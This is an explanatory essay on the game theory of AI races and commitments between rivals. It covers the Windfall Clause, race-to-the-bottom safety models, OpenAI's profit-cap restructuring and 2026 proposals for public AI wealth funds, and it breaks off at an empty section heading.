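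Powell's condition suggests that rivals would usually have better options than war. Starting from even odds, a side's chance of winning can rise by at most 50 percentage points, so no shift would justify a fight that destroyed more than a third of what was at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more. A government might still risk one if it expected a dominant rival to end its country's existence, because the alternative to war would then be worse than a smaller income. But if a crash programme or a cyberattack used up or destroyed only 5 per cent of what was at stake, a shift of just over 5 points would justify it. The commitment problem is therefore a stronger reason to expect racing and sabotage than open war, although sabotage could lead to war.

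Companies can enforce agreements in court, which states mostly cannot. A company that signs a binding contract to share its profits has to pay, as long as it remains weaker than the government that enforces the contract. But *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that common law typically does not enforce contracts over future income. Promises about conduct are even harder to rely on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards unless an outsider can enforce the promise.

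### Signals and reputation

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money to show good faith would not work, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount. It would gain even more than a peaceful state by keeping its rivals calm until it was ahead.

A public promise does better, because breaking it damages a country's reputation. But the damage has to exceed what an aggressive government would gain by exploiting its lead. If that gain is worth 100 and the damage to its reputation is 30, the promise is not credible. A country that dominated all the others might also care less about what they thought of it. And the government that made the promise may have left office by the time it has to be kept, or its leaders' aims may change once they have the power.

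Rivals don't need complete reassurance, though. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. If they give each of these a one in two chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the total risk is one in eight. Measures that lower only the last chance, to one in four, would halve the total risk, which might be enough to stop rivals from acting. Patell and Guest therefore think that showing restraint is more feasible than the worst case suggests.

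### Giving up power instead of promising

The stronger side could also give up some of the power that worries the others. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that in a basic model of this kind, shifts in power never cause war if the two sides can trade the sources of power. In the example above, B could give up enough of its future strength to keep its chance of winning at 70 per cent instead of 90. A would then have no reason to fight, even if it did not trust B.

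States have sometimes done this. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones to ease tensions with Britain and Japan. In 1951, France and West Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a joint authority, partly so that neither could secretly prepare for war. These cases show that states can trade power, but such arrangements do not always last. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty.

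Chadefaux also explains when such trades fail. Some capabilities, like a first nuclear weapon, come in one piece, so the rising side can give up only too much or too little. Knowledge and experience are hard to hand over. Many sources of power are also sources of wealth, so China, for example, might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. With AI, a country could hand over computer chips in any quantity, but not its engineers' know-how, and the same systems would serve both its economy and its army.

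Handing over power in stages limits what either side can lose at one time. If two rivals exchange assets worth 100 in ten equal steps, a cheat can take only 10. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns removing some of their own options, and each checks that the other has done so before taking its next step. They warn that some games have no such sequence of steps, and that finding out whether one exists can be computationally very hard.

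Small steps also help when concessions change the balance of power. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which one state keeps giving up territory, and each concession makes the other state a little stronger. The two never fight if power changes smoothly, but they may if the next piece of land contains a mountain pass that suddenly makes its owner much stronger. When fighting destroys a fifth of the value, Powell finds that the jump must be at least 25 points for them to fight. An agreement to share AI in stages would face the same difficulty if a single advance brought most of the military advantage.

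### Assets beyond the winner's reach

Another way to back a promise is to place something valuable where the winner will lose it by breaking its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a deposit of money, the chips would need no fixed return date, so the United States could not wait to get them back before breaking its promise.

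A deposit, like the damage to a country's reputation, deters cheating only if losing it would outweigh the gain. That is hard to arrange if AI makes the winner far richer than anyone is today. A dominant country might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

Penalties could also take effect automatically. Under the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint of serious violation would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that would cut the power to a country's military data centres if that country launched a first strike. A rival could try to set off the switch with a false alarm, and the country could build other data centres without one. Patell and Guest consider such measures speculative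 and very unlikely to win political support today.

### Programs that read each other

AI systems might be able to make promises that people cannot, because others could inspect their code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that plays for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. The simplest example, which other researchers had already found in the 1980s, is a program with two instructions:

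- If the other program is identical to this one, share.
- Otherwise, grab.

If A and B both submit this program, each gets 50. If A instead submits a program that always grabs, B's program detects the difference and grabs too, so A gets only 25. If A submits one that always shares, B's program still grabs, so A gets 0. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so sharing is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

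The equilibrium is fragile, because one extra space in either program would make both grab. Two programs could instead try to predict each other, but if each begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. In 2019, Oesterheld avoided this problem with a program that shares immediately with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, and both share. A program that always grabbed would get 25.5 on average against this one, instead of 50. Other researchers have designed programs that share if they can prove that the other program will.

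These results assume that each player sees the program that will actually make the choice and that nobody can replace it later. Neither is easy to ensure for real AI systems. Patell and Guest discuss building AI systems that would refuse to help attack other countries, but they note that developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and that anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can remove them cheaply. Other countries would have to check that the known systems refuse and that no secret ones exist. A system that refused to help with an attack could still design a technology that made the attack possible, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

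Rivals could avoid some of these problems by owning one system together. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proposes research on AI suited to joint ownership, so that countries would have less reason to build competing systems. It warns that they might still race if they could not agree on what the shared system should do.

### Whether the bargain or the conflict comes first

The essay *Freeing Thucydides* is more optimistic. It argues that rivals have never had an enforcer they could all trust with enough military power to bind them, and that AI could provide one. Advanced systems could inspect one another's internal parameters or train a common successor, which could control weapons under fixed rules. The essay concedes that inspecting a model's parameters does not by itself reveal how it will behave, but argues that rivals would accept some uncertainty if the alternative were war or falling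 hopelessly behind. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* similarly imagines the United States and China agreeing early to share future resources, with AI helping to enforce the deal.

An agreement that no one could break would also make its mistakes permanent. *Freeing Thucydides* notes that the terms would favour whoever held power at the time. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide everything among themselves.

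The essay also accepts that faster change usually makes commitment problems worse, but predicts that the higher stakes will push rivals to negotiate. One reader commented that higher stakes could instead make the risk of losing intolerable, and so lead to conflict before any agreement. They asked why AI should improve coordination faster than it increases the danger that one actor takes everything.

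The essay gives no firm answer, and says that one actor may gain a decisive advantage while the others are still learning to trust the enforcer. Fear can also lead a rival to act as soon as it expects to fall behind, whereas an enforcer is useless until someone has built it and each side has checked it. Rivals might wait for an enforcer, but only if they expected it to be ready before the balance of power shifted.

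## Pledging the winnings before the race is won

A company gives up little by promising away part of a fortune it will probably never make. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) relies on this in proposing that AI companies sign a binding contract, well before any of them is close to winning, to donate part of any historically unprecedented profit from advanced AI. A company owes money only if it makes such a profit, and the public then already has a claim to some of it.

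### What a company would sign

The contract measures a company's yearly profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that profits don't count as windfalls just because the economy has grown. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a scale that works like income tax bands. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, 1 per cent of the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of the part above 10 per cent.

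| Profit as a share of gross world product | Part of the profit owed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 34% |

Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of gross world product, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above 0.1 per cent. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1 per cent, the level at which they start to call profits a windfall. In their main example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion for that year. The small payments due before a windfall give the company a habit of paying and the recipients some experience of spending, and they would later help to prove in court that the company had meant to be bound.

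The other party to the contract would be a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues leave its design open, but they want it to do as much good as possible with each dollar, be accountable for its decisions, give the people it serves a voice, and be acceptable to the companies. These aims conflict. Equal cash payments to everyone would be easy to defend as fair, but O'Keefe and colleagues cite estimates that malaria prevention and some other health programmes do more good for the same money. Elected managers might make the distributor more legitimate without making it more effective.

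American courts generally enforce promises to charity. Some states, including California and New York, also require that somebody has acted on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up the distributor would meet this requirement.

Companies might sign such a pledge to please customers, to recruit researchers who care about such things, or to make governments less likely to seize their profits. In 1946, the Belgian mining company Union Minière feared nationalisation because it had made so much from selling uranium for the atomic bomb, so it offered the colonial government of the Congo a large sum for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

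### Safety in a race between developers

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to spread wealth. It might also make the race to build AI less dangerous, as a more equal division did in RAND's example. Estimating how much less dangerous requires a model in which each developer chooses how much speed to give up for safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

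A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its average payoff is then the same amount. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, since it would lose the race with any more caution, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

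With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.375, so the race ends in disaster five times out of eight. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, it would lose, because the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.2. Winning that way would be worth about twice the 0.1 the follower would get by coming second.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, since the two best are likely to be closer in capability. Knowledge makes it more dangerous too. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

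| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |

A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners, whereas a team that doesn't know how far along its rivals are cannot tell whether cutting corners would gain it anything. But secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements, so Armstrong and colleagues do not conclude that teams should simply keep secrets.

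### Adding a pledge

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) lets every firm in this race pledge a share τ of the prize to good causes. The variable w measures how bad a firm considers such a donation compared with disaster, just as e does for a rival's win. If w is 0.2, a firm values a dollar given away at 80 cents.

A winner that avoids disaster now gets 1 − τw instead of 1. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from what the winner keeps, plus τ(1 − w) from what the winner gives away. Losing has become less painful, so the firms race as if their enmity were smaller. Bova and colleagues show that the pledge multiplies e by

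(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

The next table keeps the lead at 0.3 and e at 0.8, and sets w at 0.2.

| Pledge (τ) | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Winner gets | A loser gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.675 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The pledge benefits the losers, as expected, but it also benefits the winner, which gives away most of the prize but is much more likely to have one. If the winner pledges 80 per cent, it loses 16 per cent of the prize's value by its own valuation, and its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 37.5 to 100 per cent. It could not have achieved that safety alone, because slowing down would only have let the follower overtake it.

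The winner prefers the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe. Here that is about 68 per cent, which leaves the winner with 0.86. Losers would prefer a larger pledge.

The effect of a pledge depends heavily on w. A company that cares almost entirely about its shareholders' returns might put w at 0.8, the same as its enmity towards rivals. Pledging half the prize would then raise safety only to 0.45, and the winner's payoff would fall from 0.375 to 0.27. In this example, no pledge benefits the winner once w exceeds about 0.73. For some values of w, a small pledge hurts the winner but a large one helps. If w is 0.6, pledging 20 per cent leaves the winner with 0.36, and pledging 80 per cent leaves it with 0.51.

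The scale of pledges that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched could raise a great deal of money for good causes, but it would do little to calm a race. Under it, a company earning a tenth of gross world product would owe 18 per cent of its profit, and no company could ever owe as much as half. Even with w at 0.2, a pledge of 18 per cent raises safety only from 0.375 to 0.44.

### Before and after a leader emerges

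The firms in that example already know who is ahead. Firms that sign earlier have to average over every possible lead, and since the lead could be tiny, only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees full safety. Bova and colleagues find that such a pledge can still be worth signing. A firm will give up more to make a race safe when the race is more dangerous. With the same capabilities as in the table of disaster risks and enmity of 0.5, two firms gain from the pledge on average if w is below 0.42, and five firms gain if w is below 0.67.

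Bova and colleagues also argue that firms would rarely want to leave an early clause once they learned their positions, because some clause would usually still suit them. But the clause that suits a leader later may be much weaker than the one it signed, so the firms best placed to win are the most likely to regret signing. In their model with two firms and w at 0.2, the winner gets 0.8 if both have pledged everything. A leader whose lead is greater than 0.4 would get more than that with no clause, since it could be fairly safe and still win. By the model's formulas, a lead that large occurs 64 per cent of the time with two firms and about a third of the time with five.

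### Who signs, and whether they pay

Bova and colleagues assume that everyone signs. They propose making the clause an assurance contract, which binds nobody until all the competitors have joined. Without that condition, the result depends on who stays out. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3, enmity of 0.8 and a pledge of 80 per cent, a follower that signs alone still stands to lose almost everything to a leader that has promised nothing. The leader's safety rises only from 0.375 to 0.39.

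If only the leader signs, its safety rises to 0.94, so in principle one company's pledge could provide most of the safety benefit. But O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would prefer a rival that could pay them in full. If the leader lost so much investment by being the only signatory that its lead shrank from 0.3 to 0.1, its safety would fall to 0.31 and its payoff to 0.26, both lower than if it had never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies could pay the distributor in shares that rank behind those of new investors, which would protect the new investors but make the donation less certain.

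The firms must also believe that the winner will pay. If they all think the chance of that is only 50 per cent, a pledge of 80 per cent has the same effect as one of 40 per cent, and safety is 0.575 instead of 1.

Finally, a disaster in the model leaves every firm with nothing. A company that expected an accident to hurt mainly other people, and to leave it with much of its profit, would gain less from safety and have less reason to pay for it. The same is true of a company that thought the race was already fairly safe. With a lead of 0.76, the winner's safety is 0.95 without any pledge, and promising 80 per cent of the prize would reduce the winner's payoff to 0.84. People disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, so some companies may expect to gain from the clause and others may expect only to lose money by it.

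### Holding a winner to its word

A company that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, so the commitment problem would arise again, this time in court. In the example for 2060, the company would save $488 billion a year by escaping the clause, and it could reasonably spend tens of billions on lawyers and lobbying. Extra spending on a lawsuit doesn't raise the chance of winning in proportion, but the lawyers drafting the clause today would still have a tiny budget by comparison. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a long reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor access to any AI that the company uses in the lawsuit. They accept that none of this would stop a company that could bribe or threaten the judges.

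Winning in court might not be enough either. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, warns that the usual way of calculating damages would probably not compensate the distributor properly, and that in many situations a judge could not order a better remedy. The clause could then be unenforceable in practice. A companion piece, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, considers whether a promise of shares would be easier to enforce than a promise of cash, since courts are more willing to order a party to hand over something unique.

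Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away so much. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that American courts judge a decision by its likely cost when the directors made it. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion, which would have seemed an absurd amount of pay if anyone had foreseen it in 2005.

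O'Keefe and colleagues' estimate of the cost is low because they assume a windfall is unlikely and distant. They give a company a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, discount at 10 per cent a year, and put the cost at about $650 million in 2010 dollars. The most generous American corporate donor of 2015 gave about $410 million on the same basis. But if the same payments were 10 per cent likely and only ten years away, the same method would put the cost at $170 billion, which directors could hardly describe as a modest expense for goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because they knew that companies would be harder to persuade to adopt the clause as a windfall came closer.

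A company might also try to make its profit disappear. Several of the obvious tricks have answers:

- Moving profit to a subsidiary would not help if the contract covered the whole corporate group.
- Paying the profit out as dividends would be illegal if the company had not first set aside what it owed.
- Selling the AI to a company that had not signed would produce a profit on the sale, and the clause would apply to that.

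It is harder to deal with a company that never reports a large profit because it spends everything on growth. Its owners could become enormously rich as its share price rose, while the company owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payments on the company's stock market value, which managers cannot push down without angering shareholders. The company might then need cash in a year when it had made no profit, unless it could pay in shares.

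Even a perfectly enforced pledge of money would leave the winner in control of the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues say that they address who benefits from advanced AI and largely avoid the question of who controls it. Bova and colleagues suggest that the prize in their model could be economic power as well as profit, but they assume that the winner can divide it and give it away. Suppose half of what a company wants is influence, or the prestige of being first, and it cannot give that half away. Pledging 80 per cent of the money then pledges only 40 per cent of the prize, and safety is again 0.575. Sharing the profits will barely slow companies that race almost entirely for power.

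### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI as their example of a precedent among AI companies. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that most of its staff had moved from its original nonprofit to a new "capped-profit" company that the nonprofit controlled. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

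According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, and press reports in 2023 said that caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 would pass 600 within ten years. OpenAI had warned at the outset that it might change the arrangements "as the world changes".

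In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove its profit cap altogether. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, Sam Altman wrote that capping profits had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many strong companies in the field. He also told reporters, according to Fortune (2025), that better access to capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier.

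All the companies in the model sign the pledge, whereas OpenAI had capped its investors' returns while competing for money with companies that had not. This difference explains why Altman's reasoning seems to contradict the model, in which companies gain more from a pledge when they have more competitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have reduced a planned $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the restructuring had not gone ahead. This suggests that a company finds it harder to raise large sums if it adopts an unusual structure when its competitors do not. But the condition applied to the whole restructuring, so it does not show how much of the investment depended on the cap alone.

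OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

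A fixed stake and a cap divide the gains differently. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation is better off with its stake if OpenAI does well by ordinary standards, and worse off in the extreme case the cap was meant for. The warrant would make up some of that shortfall. The October valuation implies the company was worth about $500 billion, so the warrant would begin to pay at around $5 trillion if no new shares were issued. New shares issued to others would also reduce the foundation's percentage stake.

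The foundation's money is at least available sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI, but he gave no timetable. At the end of 2025, the foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes (2026), *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*), and it had made about $41 million in grants that year. It had held the new stake for only two months, so the low figure is weak evidence of how much it will eventually give.

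OpenAI rewrote its own promise, but it was not entirely free to change it as it liked. It spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it credited those talks, along with advice from civic leaders, for its decision to leave the nonprofit in control. A company that was not controlled by a charity and had no distributor to sue it could have dropped a similar pledge more easily.

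### Personal pledges

Owners can also promise their own money. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett started, promise to give away more than half of their wealth, but nobody can make them do it. Technology entrepreneurs who sign the Founders Pledge make a legally binding commitment to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. O'Keefe and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people give more if they commit before they have the money, because they feel the loss less.

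A personal pledge covers only what one person owns. If founders held 10 per cent of a company and pledged 80 per cent of their stake, they would give away 8 per cent of the company's value. In the race with a lead of 0.3, a pledge of that size would raise safety from 0.375 to 0.40. It might have more effect on the founders, who would personally gain less from winning, but their investors would still expect to be paid in full. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to approach companies, partly because far fewer companies than individuals might end up with a windfall.

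## Public funds and taxes that rivals can opt out of

The Windfall Clause would bring in money only after a company had made an enormous profit. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies began to discuss giving the public shares in the companies straight away. But a company can refuse to donate shares, and a country can attract profits by taxing them less than its neighbours do. The public's share therefore depends on what happens to companies and countries that stay out.

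### Who has offered what

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), which describes itself as "a starting point for discussion", proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. According to The Decoder, the paper left open who would finance the fund. The paper also suggested higher taxes on large capital gains, lasting profits from AI and automated labour.

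In June, President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that stakes of 1 to 5 per cent were under discussion. In July, The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of a more definite offer, made in talks between OpenAI and the government. OpenAI would donate 5 per cent of its shares to a public fund, worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. It wanted other American developers to give similar stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that the talks were very preliminary and that any deal would probably need an act of Congress.

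Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make the transfer compulsory and ten times as large. His bill would put a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and they would use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought harmful. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50 per cent, according to Fortune (2026).

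Anthropic has proposed policies but has not offered a stake in itself. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) called for every American to have a capital account, which could hold shares in AI companies. It listed sovereign wealth funds and special taxes on AI among the measures worth studying if unemployment passed its historical peaks, but did not endorse any of them. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested financing a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic also committed $350 million to research and fellowships.

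By December 2026, none of these proposals had produced a fund, and no company had publicly agreed to hand over shares. Semafor reported in June that the idea would be very hard to sell outside OpenAI, and that executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* notes that the denial came from an unnamed source and that Anthropic itself declined to comment. Roll Call said Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. They lose control in January 2027, but the bill lapses with the current Congress, and a new version would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

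The schemes would pay very different amounts. The figures in the table are based on a fund paying out 5 per cent of its value each year to 340 million Americans.

| Stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 | Offered, not agreed |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $103 | Only OpenAI has offered |
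| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | $1,030 | Bill introduced, not passed |

Growing companies usually pay little or nothing in dividends, so a fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would probably have to sell shares. After ten years of such sales, a holding of 50 per cent would have shrunk to about 30 per cent, and the commission would have lost votes in proportion. Some Americans will gain from AI shares sooner, through public pension funds. Hornstein writes in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest of these funds stand to profit long before any of the new proposals takes effect.

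### Four companies and a voluntary fund

AI is unpopular in the United States, and Axios reports that some industry leaders think its image would improve if everyone shared in the wealth. But if one company shared its wealth, rivals that gave nothing would enjoy much of the goodwill too.

Suppose four firms can each give 10 to a public fund, and every unit given is worth 0.4 to each of the four. If all of them give, the total is 40, so each firm gains 16 and nets 6 after subtracting the 10 it gave. If one firm gives nothing, the total is 30, so that firm nets 12 and the others net 2 each. If nobody gives, every firm nets 0.

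| Other firms that give | Payoff from giving | Payoff from abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 0 | −6 | 0 |

A firm gets back 4 of the 10 it gives, so giving leaves it 6 worse off than not giving, whatever the others do. Yet each firm gains 6 if all four give and nothing if none do, which makes this a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Schelling's k, the smallest number of givers who do better than they would with no fund, is 3.

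The students in the Zurich experiment on conditional cooperation faced the same return of 0.4, and half of them gave more when others did. A company's directors might also give more when others did, but they would have to explain to shareholders why they had accepted 6 when they could have had 12.

The figure of 0.4 is an assumption, and a strong one for gifts as large as 5 per cent of a company. It could hold if the companies feared something worse. For example, four companies, each worth as much as OpenAI was in March, might all face some chance of a 50 per cent tax. The tax would take ten times as much as a 5 per cent gift, so if each gift lowered the chance of the tax by 4 percentage points, it would be worth about 0.4 of its cost to each company. If each gift lowered the chance by less than 2.5 points, even four gifts together would not repay the givers. The companies would then be in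 deadlock, with no reason beyond a wish to do good to want a fund. If each gift lowered the chance by more than 10 points, each company would give without waiting for the others.

### A contract that needs every signature

An assurance contract removes the gain from refusing to contribute. Suppose the contract obliges each of four firms to give 10, but only if all four sign. If the other three have signed, the fourth gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal cancels their gifts too, so it can no longer collect 12 at their expense. If another firm has already refused, signing costs nothing. No firm can therefore do worse by signing than by refusing.

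This does not guarantee that they all sign. If two firms have refused, neither can revive the contract by changing its mind alone, so both may keep refusing. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok suggested having a sponsor promise a small payment, say 1, to everyone who has signed if the contract fails. Signing then brings 1 instead of 0 when another firm refuses, and 6 instead of 0 when none does. Every firm should therefore sign regardless of what it expects the others to do, and the sponsor never has to pay.

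Neither version helps with a firm that doesn't want the fund at all. If one of the four valued each unit at 0.2, perhaps because it sells mainly to other businesses and cares less about public opinion, it would give 10 to the full scheme and get 8 from it. It would refuse, and the other three would each lose the 6 they could have had. OpenAI's plan could fail this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman proposed that every leading American developer should contribute the same share. If OpenAI made its own gift conditional on that, any one of Anthropic, Google and Meta could stop the scheme by refusing.

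A firm might also refuse because it doubts that the others would abandon the fund. Once the contract failed, the remaining three could still gain 2 each by making a new one among themselves, and the firm that refused would then get 12. If it expects this, it will refuse even though it values the fund as much as they do. To prevent that, the three would have to be willing to forgo the gain of 2 each.

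They could let the contract take effect with three signatures, so that no single firm had a veto. But each firm would then prefer to be the one left out, so they might all wait for the others to sign.

### Making everyone pay

With a compulsory levy, the government collects 10 from each firm and spends it in the same way. Each firm ends up with 6, just as under a successful contract, but none can stop the scheme by refusing. The government could instead fine firms that don't contribute. A firm saves 6 by keeping its money, so any fine above 6 would make giving the better choice.

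A company can therefore support a tax and still decline to donate, without contradicting itself. Anthropic takes roughly this position. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company offers to help fund the measures it recommends, but argues that voluntary action cannot replace rules that hold all companies to the same standard. A company also risks little by calling for a tax that nobody has enacted, so how companies lobby when a bill has a chance of passing will be better evidence of their support.

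The government can also set a levy higher than the companies would agree to. That may be good for the public, which receives the money whether or not the companies gain goodwill from it, but it gives the companies more reason to leave. Critics quoted by The Center Square argue that Sanders's bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad.

Sanders's tax is meant to happen only once, which ought to limit the damage. Investors can't undo what they have already built, and they have no reason to build less in future if they believe the tax will never return. Suppose they doubt that, and an investment of 100 in a new AI company should produce shares worth 150. If they see a 20 per cent chance that the government will take half the shares, the investment is worth 135 to them on average, and they still invest. If they put the chance above 67 per cent, they do better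 to keep their money.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

OpenAI based its idea for the public fund on Alaska, which has shared oil money with its residents for more than four decades. In 1976, Alaskans amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. By 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident.

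| Year | Dividend per resident |
|---|---|
| 1982 (the first) | $1,000 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2022 (the highest) | $3,284 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

After inflation, the 2025 dividend was worth less than a third of the first one, although the fund had grown enormously. Much of the difference is political, because the constitution protects the fund but lets politicians set the dividend. In 2016, with oil prices low and the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend budget, which would have paid each resident about $2,050. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year. Since 2018 the legislature has also drawn on the fund to pay for ordinary government, taking about 5 per cent of its average value each year. In 2025, less than a fifth of the money withdrawn went to dividends.

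Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no sign that its dividend reduced overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A much larger dividend might have a larger effect.

Alaska is a weak precedent for AI in two ways. First, its income came from oil under state-owned land, so companies had to pay the state for the oil and could not move the deposits elsewhere. AI companies own what they build and can move much of it. Second, Alaska received its royalties as money, which the fund spread over many kinds of investment. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, points out that shares in loss-making companies that have not yet gone public are a very different asset, and that OpenAI's gift will have no agreed price until the company sells shares on the stock market.

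### Four objections to public shareholding

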